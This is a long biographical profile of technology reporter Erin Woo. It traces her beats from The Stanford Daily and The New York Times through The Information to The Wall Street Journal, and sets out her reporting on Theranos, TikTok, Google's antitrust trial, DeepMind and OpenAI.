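# Erin Woo's career in technology journalism, from The New York Times to covering Google

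## Education, employers and beats

Erin Woo is an American technology reporter whom The Wall Street Journal hired in August 2026 to cover Google. She joined from The Information, a subscription technology news site, where she spent four years covering startups, then social media, then Google and, in her last months, OpenAI. Before that she spent a year at The New York Times on a fellowship for technology reporters.

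Each of those subjects was a beat, a company or field that a reporter covers continuously. A reporter who stays on a beat long enough gets to know people inside the company and may hear of its plans before it announces them. This leads to many exclusives, which are stories that one outlet publishes first, often based on unnamed sources or internal documents. The Information labels such stories "Exclusive", as it did in December 2025 with Woo's *Inside the Balancing Act Over Google's Compute Crunch*. It also runs briefings, short news items that often summarise a filing, an announcement or another outlet's report.

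Google's parent company is Alphabet, whose *2026 Q1 Earnings Transcript* (2026) lists Sundar Pichai as chief executive of both companies. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini family of AI models, and Google's chatbot built on them is also called Gemini. A reporter on "Google and Alphabet", the usual wording for Woo's beat, may therefore cover search advertising one week and AI research the next.

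### Stanford and the internships

Woo grew up in Atlanta and studied communications and creative writing at Stanford University. *Letter from the editor*, her farewell column in the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, is the fullest account of her start in journalism. She published it on 3 June 2021, ten days before she graduated.

She joined the paper in her first autumn at the university and tried to leave that winter. Her editors asked her to finish one last piece, and a university spokesperson took so long to answer her questions that she had changed her mind by the time the reply came. She became a copy editor in the spring, and in her second year she became a news desk editor and then news managing editor. She went abroad twice, and recalled checking the paper's page schedule from Berlin and filing a breaking story from overseas.

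In her final spring she became editor in chief of Volume 259 (the paper numbers its editorial terms), a post she thought she had already missed. Layo Laniyan was her executive editor, and the two introduced the new volume to readers in *Letter from the editors*. In her farewell, Woo listed the creation of news beat reporters, opinion columnists and a diversity team among the changes she was proudest of. She also praised the paper's sustained coverage of a campaign to turn African and African American Studies into a full department, and gave Laniyan much of the credit for it.

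Much of the column is about what went wrong. Woo wrote of "mortifying gaffes" and gaps in coverage, and took responsibility for the errors. She and her editors had not worked out how to repair the paper's relations with certain campus communities and recruit staff from them while also holding activists and student representatives from those communities to account. She observed that professional news organisations did not seem to have worked this out either.

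By then she had also interned at The Mercury News in San Jose and the New York public radio station WNYC, covering local news at both. The WNYC internship is easier to date because the station's page for her, *Erin Woo*, lists two pieces from late 2019. The first, from 18 October, was a remembrance of Chuen Kwok, an 83-year-old immigrant from Hong Kong who was living on the city's streets when someone killed him. The second, from 13 December, previewed the 120th annual Christmas Bird Count.

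Stanford's *Rebele Internship Alums*, a list of students who held the university's journalism internships, gives the year 2019 beside Woo's name. It gives no outlet, and its years are academic years, so it does not establish when she was at The Mercury News.

### The New York Times, 2021–2022

Woo went directly from Stanford to The New York Times. When The Information hired her in 2022, Talking Biz News, a site that follows job moves among business journalists, reported that she had been a technology reporting fellow at the Times "for the past year". According to later notices on the site, she covered startups and venture capital there.

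Several of Woo's Times articles concern founders who claimed more than their companies had achieved. The best known is Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company, Theranos, collapsed after The Wall Street Journal published exposés of it in 2015 and 2016. In November 2021 Woo and her Times colleague Erin Griffith wrote about how the affair had changed journalism. *How Elizabeth Holmes soured the media on Silicon Valley* (Roush, 2021) quotes their argument that the technology press had been largely positive for about a decade. Coverage became more probing, they wrote, after reporters found that they had helped to build up a founder who was misleading the world about her company. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley at the University of Washington, told them that Holmes had become a "fable" about not simply believing what such companies say.

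The two reporters attributed the change only partly to Holmes. They also cited reporting on Facebook's part in the 2016 presidential election, scandals at Uber, #MeToo accusations and labour disputes at technology companies, and a growing recognition that the industry had become the dominant force in the world economy. On that evidence, Theranos is more useful for dating the change in coverage than for explaining it, since reporters had several other reasons to grow sceptical in the same few years.

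A jury convicted Holmes on 3 January 2022, and Griffith and Woo (2022) reported the verdict for the Times in *Elizabeth Holmes Found Guilty of Four Charges of Fraud*. *Elizabeth Holmes Found Guilty of Four Counts of Fraud*, in CLP, a trade magazine for clinical laboratories, carried part of the Times report. According to the CLP article, the trial evidence covered faked demonstrations, falsified validation reports, misleading claims about contracts and overstated financial figures. Before it shut down in 2018, Theranos had voided two years of blood tests and paid to settle investors' lawsuits and fraud charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Prosecutors argued that Holmes's conduct went beyond what those settlements addressed and was criminal. They said investors had lost hundreds of millions of dollars and patients had received unreliable results.

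Woo was the sole author of a companion piece that day, *What Happens Next To Elizabeth Holmes*. It covered the next steps in the case, according to the digest in KFF Health News' *Jury Finds Blood Testing Firm Founder Elizabeth Holmes Guilty*. The jury had not agreed on three of the charges, and Judge Edward J. Davila planned to declare a mistrial on those, which would allow the government to retry them. Holmes would stay out of custody for now. Woo reported that the court would probably set a sentencing date at a hearing the following week.

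For her last big story at the Times, she and Maureen Farrell investigated Bolt, whose software lets shoppers pay on a merchant's website with one click. PYMNTS's *Report Says One-Click Startup Bolt Pumped Up Financials* dates the story to 10 May 2022. Ryan Breslow had founded Bolt at 19, left Stanford to run it, and raised money at a valuation of $11 billion. The Times interviewed dozens of current and former employees, clients and investors, according to Newser's *Another Silicon Valley Whiz Kid Accused of Exaggerating Everything* (2022). Judging by the headlines of both summaries, the investigation found that Bolt had made its business look stronger than it was. The findings came largely from interviews and, unlike the case against Holmes, had not gone through a criminal trial.

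### Startups and social media at The Information, 2022–2024

The Information hired Woo to cover startups and venture capital, starting in June 2022, and she continued to cover Bolt there. Bolt had announced layoffs on 25 May, about two weeks after the Times investigation. As one measure of their size, Fortune (2022) cited the Times's report that membership of the company's main channel on the messaging service Slack fell from 900 in the morning to 660 by midday.

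The following week, Woo reported in *Bolt, Facing Challenges, Cuts Costs and Lowers Growth Target* that the company had laid off around 250 people, which fits the drop on Slack. She wrote that Bolt had told its remaining staff on Wednesday, which would have been 1 June, that it would keep cutting costs. She also wrote that its $11 billion valuation was more than 300 times its revenue, which implies revenue below about $37 million. She described Bolt as a symbol of overheated startup funding during the pandemic that was now trying to become a symbol of thrift.

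The wider market was also weakening, and much of her work that summer covered the growing scarcity of money. In August 2022 she wrote *Startup Workers Find Founders Cashed Out When They Couldn't* with Becky Peterson and Kevin McLaughlin. The story covered an old grievance in the industry. Startups pay their staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private, and a founder can sometimes arrange a sale when employees cannot. The Information labelled the story an exclusive, as it did her report the same month on investors who were being selective about financial technology companies after the boom.

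Her author page also lists briefings from these months. One returned to the Theranos case, reporting that a jury had found Balwani, the company's former chief operating officer, guilty on all counts in July 2022. The briefings have no byline, so they are weaker evidence of what she wrote herself than the exclusives are.

Woo's biography on The Information's author page, as archived in April 2026, lists social media as her beat there and mentions venture capital and startups only in connection with The New York Times. Talking Biz News reports that she covered startups at both. Talking Biz News is right, because the articles listed below the biography for July and August 2022 include one on venture investors taking the summer off and another on acquisition talks between two startups, Carta and Vauban. The biography's writer probably left out her earliest beat there to keep it short.

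Some time after August 2022 and no later than 2024, Woo moved to social media, covering Twitter, TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat. Her stories on the beat included *TikTok Plans Seattle Beachhead for Shopping Expansion*, an exclusive under her sole byline. Her author page at The Information, which lists stories from newest to oldest, places it directly above an item that refers to "X, Formerly Twitter", so it dates from after Elon Musk renamed Twitter in July 2023. TikTok was then building a business selling goods inside its video app, which made Seattle, Amazon's home city, a pointed choice of location.

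While covering social networks, Woo was also on a team that won a business journalism award for coverage of OpenAI in 2023. She was still reporting on TikTok in April 2024, when she wrote about its plans for virtual influencers.

### Google, OpenAI and The Wall Street Journal, 2024–2026

The Information moved her to Google and Alphabet between April 2024, the date of the TikTok story, and 22 November 2024, when an archive saved a copy of the undated announcement on Talking Biz News. She kept the beat until the spring of 2026, and much of her reporting in that period covered Google's AI models and the computing power behind them.

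On 3 June 2026, Roush (2026) announced in *The Information's Woo moves to the OpenAI beat* that her primary beat was now OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and one of Google's main rivals in AI. On 10 August, Roush (2026) reported in *WSJ hires Woo to cover Google* that she was leaving for The Wall Street Journal and would start later that month. The new job returned her to covering Google, as she had before June.

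Archived copies of Woo's author page from February, March and April 2026 predate both changes. They describe her as The Information's reporter on Google and Alphabet, which was correct at the time. Her employer has since changed, though the description of her beat happens to be correct again.

The Journal had lost a Google reporter, Katherine Blunt, earlier that summer. She had moved from its energy beat to cover Google and Alphabet in April 2025, according to Roush (2025) in *WSJ taps Blunt to cover Alphabet and Google*. For a little over a year, she and Woo covered the same companies for competing outlets. On 22 June 2026, Roush (2026) reported in *Blunt departs WSJ for Brunswick Group* that Blunt would join the advisory firm as a partner on 13 July. Seven weeks after that report, he reported Woo's hiring but did not link it to Blunt's departure.

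## Reporting on Google, Alphabet and DeepMind

All of Woo's Google stories identified in the available sources date from her time at The Information, before she moved to The Wall Street Journal.

Woo's author page lists each story by its headline, sometimes with a one-line summary, and the openings of some articles are free to read. Archived copies of the page and her report on Meta's talks with Google give 52 different items on Google, Alphabet or YouTube, Google's video site, dated from September 2024 to the spring of 2026. Each copy shows only five items, so these are only a sample of her work. Thirty of the items have no byline and are mostly briefings. Woo wrote 16 of the rest alone and six with colleagues.

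| Subject | Items | By Woo alone |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust, regulation and other legal disputes | 16 | 5 |
| Products, usage and finances | 13 | 6 |
| Staff and organisation | 10 | 4 |
| Rivals and business partners | 10 | 1 |
| Harms and military uses of AI | 3 | 0 |

Legal disputes account for the largest share of the 52 items, mostly because of one trial. Only three briefings cover AI safety, two on employees' opposition to military work and one on a model that Google withdrew after a senator accused it of defaming her. None of the items is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

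### DeepMind's growth and Google's staff

Google merged its two AI units, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. Two years later, The Information published Woo's *Google DeepMind's Expanding Org*, which described the combined laboratory as almost constantly in flux while Google tried to catch up with ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, had taken over the Gemini chatbot and the team behind Google AI Studio, which makes software for developers building apps with Gemini. He had also gained research teams building AI models in other parts of Google. An org chart published with the article added more than a dozen names to the nine that the site had previously listed under Hassabis.

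The Information's chart, last updated on 8 September 2025, showed 24 leaders and a staff of about 5,600, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Part of that increase came from moving existing Google teams into the laboratory, and the chart's public summary does not separate transfers from new hires. The figures therefore reflect the growth of Hassabis's authority better than the pace at which Google was recruiting AI researchers.

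Google staff discussed some of these moves openly. Neowin reported an update from Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, about more teams joining Google DeepMind. Woo mainly added the names and reporting lines that outsiders would struggle to piece together. Such details go out of date quickly. Soon after her article, a briefing in The Information reported that Google had replaced the head of the Gemini chatbot with Josh Woodward, who would also keep running Google Labs, which develops experimental products. By that summer, the chatbot's vice president of engineering had also left during another reorganisation, according to a briefing in The Information.

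Woo's next signed story on Google's workforce was *Google Strips DEI Language From Some Internal Research Studies*, an exclusive published in The Information in about March 2025. She reported that Google employees had told staff doing user research on the company's devices to remove diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) language from their work or restrict access to the documents. The researchers received a list of words to replace. For example, they were to write "build for all" or "universal design" instead of "product equity and inclusion". They also had to go back through their old studies, including those from several years earlier.

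The story relied on one person with direct knowledge of the instructions, and its opening paragraphs include no response from Google. One source is weak support for a claim about a company of Google's size, but Woo limited the claim to some studies in one area of the business.

Google's public decisions made the account more plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had dropped its diversity hiring goals that February. Pichai had aimed in 2020 to raise the share of under-represented groups in Google's leadership by 30% by 2025, and the Black share of leadership posts had since risen from 2.6% to 5.1%. Google also removed the emphasis on equity from its responsible AI team's mission statement, according to Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team’s mission statement, removing equity focus*. Neither change confirms what managers told the device researchers, but the edited mission statement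 shows that Google was revising its vocabulary as well as its hiring policy.

Woo had firmer evidence for other stories about staff. On 29 October 2025 she reported on a reorganisation at YouTube from a conference hosted by The Information. A top YouTube executive, evidently the chief business officer Mary Ellen Coe, who appears in the accompanying photograph, said there that the changes partly reflected the growing importance of subscriptions. An executive's public statement is strong evidence of the company's stated reasons, though the company may have had others. YouTube was also offering employees voluntary buyouts, or payments for agreeing to leave, according to a briefing in The Information. Google had made a similar offer in early 2025 to staff working on Android, Chrome and Pixel devices. Nine months before that offer, it had put those teams under a single executive, Rick Osterloh,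 who then oversaw more than 20,000 people, The Information reported.

In July 2025 Woo wrote that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had called the United Nations "transparently antisemitic" in a message to colleagues. The Information published the story under her byline alone and did not label it an exclusive.

The two briefings on military work are from spring 2026. After employees objected to a contract with the Pentagon, Google defended its military business. The Information contrasted this with the company's response to protests in 2018 over Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract, which Google chose not to renew. Soon afterwards, employees at Google DeepMind began trying to form a union. They wanted to stop the US military from using their technology and Israel from using it through a cloud computing project called Nimbus. On Woo's beat, both stories were labour disputes over how AI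 is used and who controls it.

### Gemini's standing with developers and users

Woo's exclusive *Why AI Developers Are Skipping Google's Gemini* came out in The Information in September 2024, when she was also still writing about Snap. Developers' choices matter to Google because they usually pay a supplier for each request their software sends to a model, and one popular app can generate a great many requests. The Information's listing gives only the headline and Woo's sole byline, not the developers' reasons or how many she spoke to.

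Developers' opinions began to improve fairly soon. When Google revealed the second generation of Gemini, a year after developers first saw the original, Woo's colleague Palazzolo, who covered AI, described a warmer reception in *Developers Are Cautiously Optimistic About Google AI*. In about January 2026, Woo returned to the subject with another exclusive, *Google's Gemini Sees Developer Requests More Than Double in Five Months*, which The Information also published under her name alone.

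Her 2026 headline is consistent with the one from 2024, since a product that developers once avoided can grow quickly from a low base. But the number of requests is an imperfect measure of popularity, because it rises both when more developers choose Gemini and when existing customers' software calls the model more often. A doubling also does not show whether Google was gaining on OpenAI, whose own traffic may have been growing just as fast.

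Coding remained a weakness for Gemini. The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg, said the next version of the model was delayed in 2026 because its coding ability fell short of Google's internal goals. Google had updated the training data to improve it, but one of Bloomberg's sources called the results disappointing. Google replied that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and testing the upgraded Pro with partners. Several Google teams, including DeepMind, Google Cloud and Android, were building coding tools for developers at the same time. Gemini could therefore attract far more requests overall and still disappoint programmers, who are among the most demanding users of such models.

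Google's main advantage with ordinary users was that it could add Gemini to products they already had. The Information reported in a briefing that Google had begun including the chatbot in subscriptions to Workspace, its office software package, after charging at least $20 per user per month for it. In another briefing, it reported that users could choose to connect Gemini to their search history, which would let Google personalise answers with information that OpenAI did not have.

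By the summer of 2025, use of Gemini had grown dramatically over six months, though it still trailed ChatGPT. The Information later reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini and 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. The gap was wider than the difference between those figures, because a monthly count includes people who used the chatbot only once that month.

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Woo was the sole author of an edition of AI Agenda, The Information's AI newsletter, about the release, and a briefing on the site reported that the model outperformed its predecessor on every major benchmark. Shortly before, Google had pulled a version of Gemma, its family of openly available models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn accused the model of fabricating rape allegations against her. The briefing about Gemma is the only item in the sample about harm that someone attributed to a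 Google model's output.

In July 2025, Woo reported in The Information that Alphabet had raised its estimate for capital spending to $85 billion while profits from its cloud business grew. Unlike her exclusives about internal decisions, this story was based on the company's public quarterly results.

### The search remedies trial

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. The contract that made Google the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser was central to the case. Another trial opened in April 2025 to decide what changes Google would have to make. The Justice Department wanted it to sell its Chrome browser and share search data with competitors, among other measures. Woo covered the proceedings in signed articles, and her author page also lists several briefings on them.

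Many of these items were about AI. The Information reported in a briefing that government lawyers had argued that Google's contracts to distribute Gemini repeated the methods it had used to protect its search engine. It also reported that, before losing the case, Google had considered requiring phone makers to install Gemini alongside Search and Chrome. This would have put Gemini in front of people who had never chosen it, much as default settings had done for search.

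The government was also concerned about data. Search engines record what people look for and which results they choose, and Google's dominance gave it far more of these records than any competitor. *Google Used Search Data to Train AI Models*, a briefing, covered the argument that Google was using its position in search to strengthen its AI products. Whether training on search data gave Gemini a decisive advantage is harder to establish than whether Google did it, and the briefing's summary includes no measure of the advantage.

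The dispute mattered in practice to OpenAI, which had asked Google for access to search data and been refused. Woo alone wrote *OpenAI Would Buy Chrome, Executive Testifies* and *OpenAI's Bid To Get Google's Search Data*, an edition of AI Agenda. Sworn testimony from a named executive is better evidence than an anonymous account. But OpenAI stood to gain from the remedies its witness was discussing, so its account of how hard it was to compete should be treated with some care.

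Some of the reporting from that spring helped Google's side. According to one briefing, Google's advertising chief believed the "writing is on the wall" for search queries that generate advertising revenue, because ChatGPT would take them. ChatGPT was already drawing searches away from Google, though not searches for shopping. The case for drastic remedies was weaker if a chatbot could take Google's users without help from a court.

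Mehta's remarks in court only partly predicted his decision. Early in the trial he questioned a Chrome sale and signalled support for making Google share some search data. In closing arguments he questioned the proposed restrictions on AI, but called a Chrome sale "a little cleaner and a little more elegant" than some of the alternatives. In September 2025 he let Google keep Chrome and continue its payments to Apple, but barred it from making exclusive deals and ordered it to share data. The early briefings were right about his thinking on data, but a reader who relied on the closing arguments might have expected Google to have to sell Chrome.

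Woo was the sole author of the main article on the ruling, and The Information then published her follow-up, *Judge's Google Data Sharing Order Leaves Small Rivals Hanging*. Judging by its headline, the order left smaller competitors uncertain about how much they would gain. A briefing from around January 2026 covered the naming of a technical committee to enforce the remedy.

Google's control of search affected websites as well as competitors. In July 2025 Woo wrote *Why Cloudflare Can't Block Google From Scraping Websites For Its AI Products*. Cloudflare provides security and other services to websites, and scraping means collecting their contents automatically. The trial involved a similar issue of how Google's position in search affected the material available for its AI.

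### Meta's talks about Gemini and Gemma

On 25 September 2025, Woo reported in The Information that employees of Meta, a Google rival, had talked to Google Cloud about using Google's AI models to improve Meta's advertising business. She cited people with knowledge of the conversations. She described the talks as a sign that Meta's difficulties with its own AI had led it to consider other companies' technology, at least until its reorganised AI teams had improved its models.

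Other outlets relayed more of the article. According to Reuters, the Meta employees had proposed fine-tuning Gemini and Gemma (training them further) on Meta's advertising data to target ads better. Developers can download Gemma and run it on their own computers, but using Gemini this way would have involved Google much more closely. PYMNTS's *Meta Denies Report It’s Considering Google AI Models for Ad Business* adds that the models would have helped to summarise ads for the system that decides which ads each person sees.

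Woo reported that the talks were at an early stage and might not lead to an agreement. Reuters repeated that caution but also referred to Meta's "move to pick Google's AI over its own in-house models", although Meta had not yet made a choice. In *Meta has discussed using Google’s AI to help with ads*, Molla more carefully described the idea as a possible interim step. Molla also quoted a passage from Woo's article calling it "striking" that Meta would consider Google's technology for advertising. The two companies compete for advertisers, and advertising is Meta's main source of revenue.

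Alphabet declined to comment to Reuters. Meta denied the report, telling PYMNTS that it had always built its own systems for targeting and recommending ads and was using Google's models only to compare their performance with its own. Andy Stone, Meta's communications director, made the same point on Threads. In EMARKETER's *Meta weighs Gemini to test strength of its ad systems*, a company source described the plan as a test of how well Meta's systems understood content and said Meta did not intend to integrate Gemini into them.

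In its denial, Meta accepted Woo's report that it was evaluating Google's models in connection with its advertising systems and disputed only the purpose. Fine-tuning a model on Meta's own data goes further than a simple benchmark, in which engineers compare an unmodified outside model with their own. It could still be part of a more thorough test, because a general model may do badly on ads until it has been trained on enough of them. Both accounts may be accurate if some employees hoped to use Gemini and the company had approved only a comparison.

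Meta also had reasons to keep its own technology. That July, Zuckerberg had told investors that new recommendation models had increased ad conversions (purchases or other desired actions prompted by an ad) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook in one quarter.

Other reporting showed that Meta was willing to use Google's AI elsewhere. Huang and Palazzolo reported in *Meta’s AI Leaders Discuss Using Google, OpenAI Models in Apps* that the heads of Meta's new AI organisation had discussed using Gemini for conversational features. Meta also gave its employees Google's AI tools, including the research assistant NotebookLM Pro, according to Gazetteer. Meta said in an internal memo that it was building its own tools and working with others "where it makes sense". This supports Woo's broader point that Meta was turning to outside technology, but a research assistant for employees is very different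 from a system that chooses ads for Facebook's users. There is good evidence for the talks, but the claim that Meta intended to run its advertising on Gemini still rests only on Woo's unnamed sources.

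## Co-authors, shared stories and commentary

Woo was the only author of her story on Meta's talks with Google, but she shared many of her other bylines. Across 45 archived copies, her author page at The Information lists 201 different items from July 2022 to May 2026. Fifty-eight have two or more authors, and 39 have Woo as sole author. The other 104 show no byline and are mostly briefings.

A missing byline may only reflect the page's design. One copy of a briefing on Donald Trump's censorship case against YouTube has no byline, but another copy from The Information has Woo's name under it. The count may therefore miss some briefings she wrote with colleagues.

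Twenty-nine people share at least one byline with her. The table lists those with three or more.

| Co-author | Shared items | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Amir Efrati | 13 | OpenAI and other AI companies |
| Stephanie Palazzolo | 12 | OpenAI and startups competing with it |
| Kate Clark | 7 | Venture capital and startup funding |
| Aaron Holmes | 6 | Microsoft |
| Maria Heeter | 5 | Startups |
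| Kalley Huang | 4 | Meta and AI researchers |
| Sri Muppidi | 4 | AI companies' deals and products |
| Juro Osawa | 4 | TikTok |
| Kaya Yurieff | 4 | TikTok and YouTube |
| Jing Yang | 3 | TikTok |
| Natasha Mascarenhas | 3 | AI acquisitions |
| Becky Peterson | 3 | Startups and Tesla |

Only Efrati and Palazzolo were frequent co-authors by this measure, and one or both of them worked on 21 of the 58 shared items. The copies are a sample of a longer list, so differences of one or two among the other names mean little. The count leaves out at least two shared pieces, a newsletter Woo wrote with Palazzolo in October 2025 and her April 2024 report with Yang and Osawa that TikTok was testing AI-generated virtual influencers for advertisements.

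### Stories across beats

Woo's co-authors changed with her beat. All five of her stories with Heeter are about startups. In one, published in The Information in autumn 2022, they reported that some companies were raising money in "up rounds in name only". An up round is a sale of shares at a higher price than in the startup's previous round, so even a nominal one spared these companies an official cut in valuation.

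Clark wrote Dealmaker, the site's newsletter on startup investing. That same autumn she, Woo and Aidan Ryan reported that the investment firm Sequoia Capital and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance were standing by their promises to help fund Musk's purchase of Twitter. Woo covered investors at the time and would later cover Twitter.

Covering TikTok required reporting on two continents because its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, while the greatest threat to the app came from Washington. Osawa works in Hong Kong and previously wrote about Chinese technology companies for The Wall Street Journal, according to his staff page at The Information, *Juro Osawa*. Yang, who grew up in mainland China, covered ByteDance and the shopping app Temu, among other companies.

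In March 2024 the House of Representatives voted 352 to 65 for a bill that would force ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. Osawa, Yang and Woo reported in The Information that TikTok had spent years developing a data security plan, which Washington had ignored. The byline doesn't show who reported what, but the three probably divided the work by beat, with Woo following the app from San Francisco.

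Yang, Clark and Woo also reported that month that TikTok was losing money, which they called an "open secret". In 2023, Woo and Yang had reported in The Information that TikTok's shopping business would probably lose more than $500 million in the United States that year.

The bill also affected people who earned their living on the app. Yurieff covered them for The Information, which she had joined in 2021 to launch its Creator Economy newsletter, according to the site's *Kaya Yurieff*. As the bill cleared a House committee, Yurieff, Woo and Osawa reported in The Information that TikTok had reactivated its lobby of creators. Later that spring, after Congress passed the bill, Woo and Yurieff reported that the company was planning layoffs in operations and marketing.

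After Woo began covering Google, her shared stories were often about deals between companies that different reporters covered. Huang covered Meta, social media and AI, according to The Information's *Kalley Huang*. In July 2025, she and Woo reported in The Information that Meta had hired three Google researchers who had worked on a gold-medal-winning AI model. The same month, Miles Kruppa, Mascarenhas and Woo reported that Google would pay $2.4 billion for staff and intellectual property from Windsurf, a coding startup whose talks with OpenAI had ended.

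In spring 2026 Muppidi, Woo and Efrati reported the largest such deal in The Information, writing that Anthropic had committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips. Google was also an investor in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini, so it stood to gain as both a supplier and a shareholder.

The reporters' beats do not explain every shared byline. Around April 2025, Huang and Woo reported in The Information that Meta had asked Amazon and Microsoft to help fund Llama, its family of AI models. Huang covered Meta, but Woo covered Google, which is not mentioned in the headline. Woo may have had sources from her years covering social media, or may have heard about the request from someone at a competing cloud company.

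Five of the six stories Woo wrote with Holmes are about Microsoft. In late 2025, the two reported with Efrati in The Information that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was pressing his deputies to improve the company's AI assistant, Copilot, more quickly. Woo and four colleagues also wrote an oral history of the rain-soaked 2023 Burning Man festival, which was not part of anyone's beat.

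Some shared stories fell entirely within Woo's own beat. She and Sylvia Varnham O'Regan reported in The Information that Google was investigating a weeks-long security breach involving a contractor. They later wrote about how inflammatory posts by an AI researcher, whom Google had hired in a $2.7 billion deal, tested the company's limits on employees' speech. Neither headline suggests that a second company was involved, so they may have shared the work because they had different sources.

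### OpenAI and the 2023 award

OpenAI is the main subject of 14 of the 58 shared items, all from before it became Woo's primary beat. In 2022, while covering startups, she reported in The Information with Holmes, Clark and Efrati that the company was in advanced talks with Microsoft for more funding, at a valuation of nearly $20 billion. In January 2023 she wrote about the two companies again in *Microsoft + OpenAI*, with Holmes and Jessica Lessin, the site's founder and editor-in-chief.

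Woo was therefore familiar with OpenAI when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, although her beat by then was social media. She co-wrote three exclusives in The Information about the next few days. The first, with Anissa Gardizy, Holmes and Efrati, reported the interim chief executive's assurance that Microsoft had "utmost confidence" in the company. The second, with Gardizy and Efrati, reported that OpenAI was "optimistic" about bringing back Altman and Greg Brockman, its co-founder. The third, with Efrati, reported that both men had arrived at the company's headquarters while executives pushed to reinstate them. Altman was chief executive again within five days of his dismissal.

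The coverage won The Information a *2023 Best in Business Award* from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), an American association of business journalists. The entry, *OpenAI Fires Its CEO*, won the Breaking News category for small news organisations. The awards attracted 1,103 entries from 181 news organisations. SABEW credited Woo, Gardizy, Holmes, Efrati, Jon Victor, Palazzolo, Clark and Cory Weinberg, in that order.

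SABEW named the entry but not the articles in it. The three exclusives are likely candidates, since all their authors are among the winners. The entry probably also included other work, because Victor, Palazzolo, Clark and Weinberg have no byline on any of the three. Woo is listed first, out of alphabetical order, on each exclusive and on the award. This suggests that she had a leading part in the coverage, but it doesn't show how much of the reporting she did.

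Jessica Lessin shared the judges' comments with her staff in *The Information Honored with Five ‘Best in Business’ Journalism Awards*. The judges called the OpenAI stories "well-sourced" and praised their "good, real-time context". By her count, only The New York Times won more awards that year.

Woo's later reporting on OpenAI, usually with Palazzolo, covered its models, staff and finances. In August 2024, she, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI was racing to launch a reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, to boost its chatbot business. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released a first version the next month as o1.

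That autumn Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, resigned, and other senior staff left around the same time. In *Behind OpenAI’s Staff Churn*, published in The Information, the three reporters attributed the departures to turf wars, burnout and pay demands. Such explanations can be hard to confirm, because people who leave a company and people who stay often describe the same dispute differently. The reporters also wrote that OpenAI was putting more effort into AI that writes software as it competed with Anthropic.

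Some of the people who left OpenAI reappeared in later stories. In 2025 Palazzolo, Woo and Rocket Drew described how Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Murati founded, planned to compete with OpenAI and others. In early 2026 Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that an exodus of staff was testing investors' willingness to value the startup at $50 billion. One of those who left Thinking Machines was Barret Zoph, a former OpenAI vice president. A 2024 briefing on Woo's page had covered his plans for his own startup. OpenAI rehired him and, the two reporters wrote, put him in charge of its push to sell to businesses.

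Muppidi, Holmes, Palazzolo and Woo reported in The Information in May 2025 that OpenAI planned to cut the share of revenue it paid to Microsoft once it had restructured. That August, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati described OpenAI's "rocky path" to GPT-5, its main model release of the year. In the autumn, Woo and Muppidi reported that OpenAI was moving into AI-generated music, where it could compete with the startup Suno.

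Woo's knowledge of Google helped with a story about OpenAI in November 2025, around the release of Gemini 3. She and Palazzolo reported in The Information that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in a memo to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's resurgence. The memo is good evidence of what Altman wanted employees to hear, and he had little reason to exaggerate a competitor's strength unless he hoped to make them work harder.

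Woo took over the OpenAI beat in June 2026 and had it for about ten weeks before The Wall Street Journal hired her. The latest archived copy of her author page is from May, so it includes none of her work from that period.

### Newsletters and commentary

Woo's own voice is easiest to find in The Information's newsletters, where reporters address readers more informally than in news stories. One of them, AI Agenda, goes out four times a week. Palazzolo is its main writer, according to The Information's *AI Agenda Newsletter*, but colleagues write some editions. Woo has written at least three alone and at least three with co-authors, two with Palazzolo and one with Victor.

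Woo and Victor share only one item in the count, the edition from 18 September 2024. Its headline presents Snap's new glasses as evidence that AI wearables were still far off. The edition opens with Nvidia's $165 million offer for OctoAI, an AI software startup. Woo and Victor wrote in The Information that most of OctoAI's shareholders would not receive much of the money.

A day earlier, Woo had written about Snap under her name alone in The Information's Creator Economy newsletter. She wrote that Snapchat was more than a decade old and "showing its wear", and called the app "a jumble", a blunter judgement than she would normally make in a news story.

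In October 2025 OpenAI released a web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In *AI Agenda*, Woo and Palazzolo called it "yet another example of OpenAI expanding its reach into consumers' online lives". They reminded readers that The Information had first reported the plan almost a year earlier.

Later events tested predictions in two of her analyses outside the newsletters. In May 2025, Woo correctly predicted in The Information that Google would probably emerge "battered but intact" from the search case, four months before the judge let it keep Chrome. The year before, she and Osawa had argued that TikTok's best hope against a ban was a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected that challenge in January 2025, but Trump delayed the ban for 75 days, The Information reported. Both pieces assess a company's prospects and leave open whether the government's case against it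 was justified.

No opinion of Woo's own on AI risk, safety or regulation appears in the newsletters and articles identified here.
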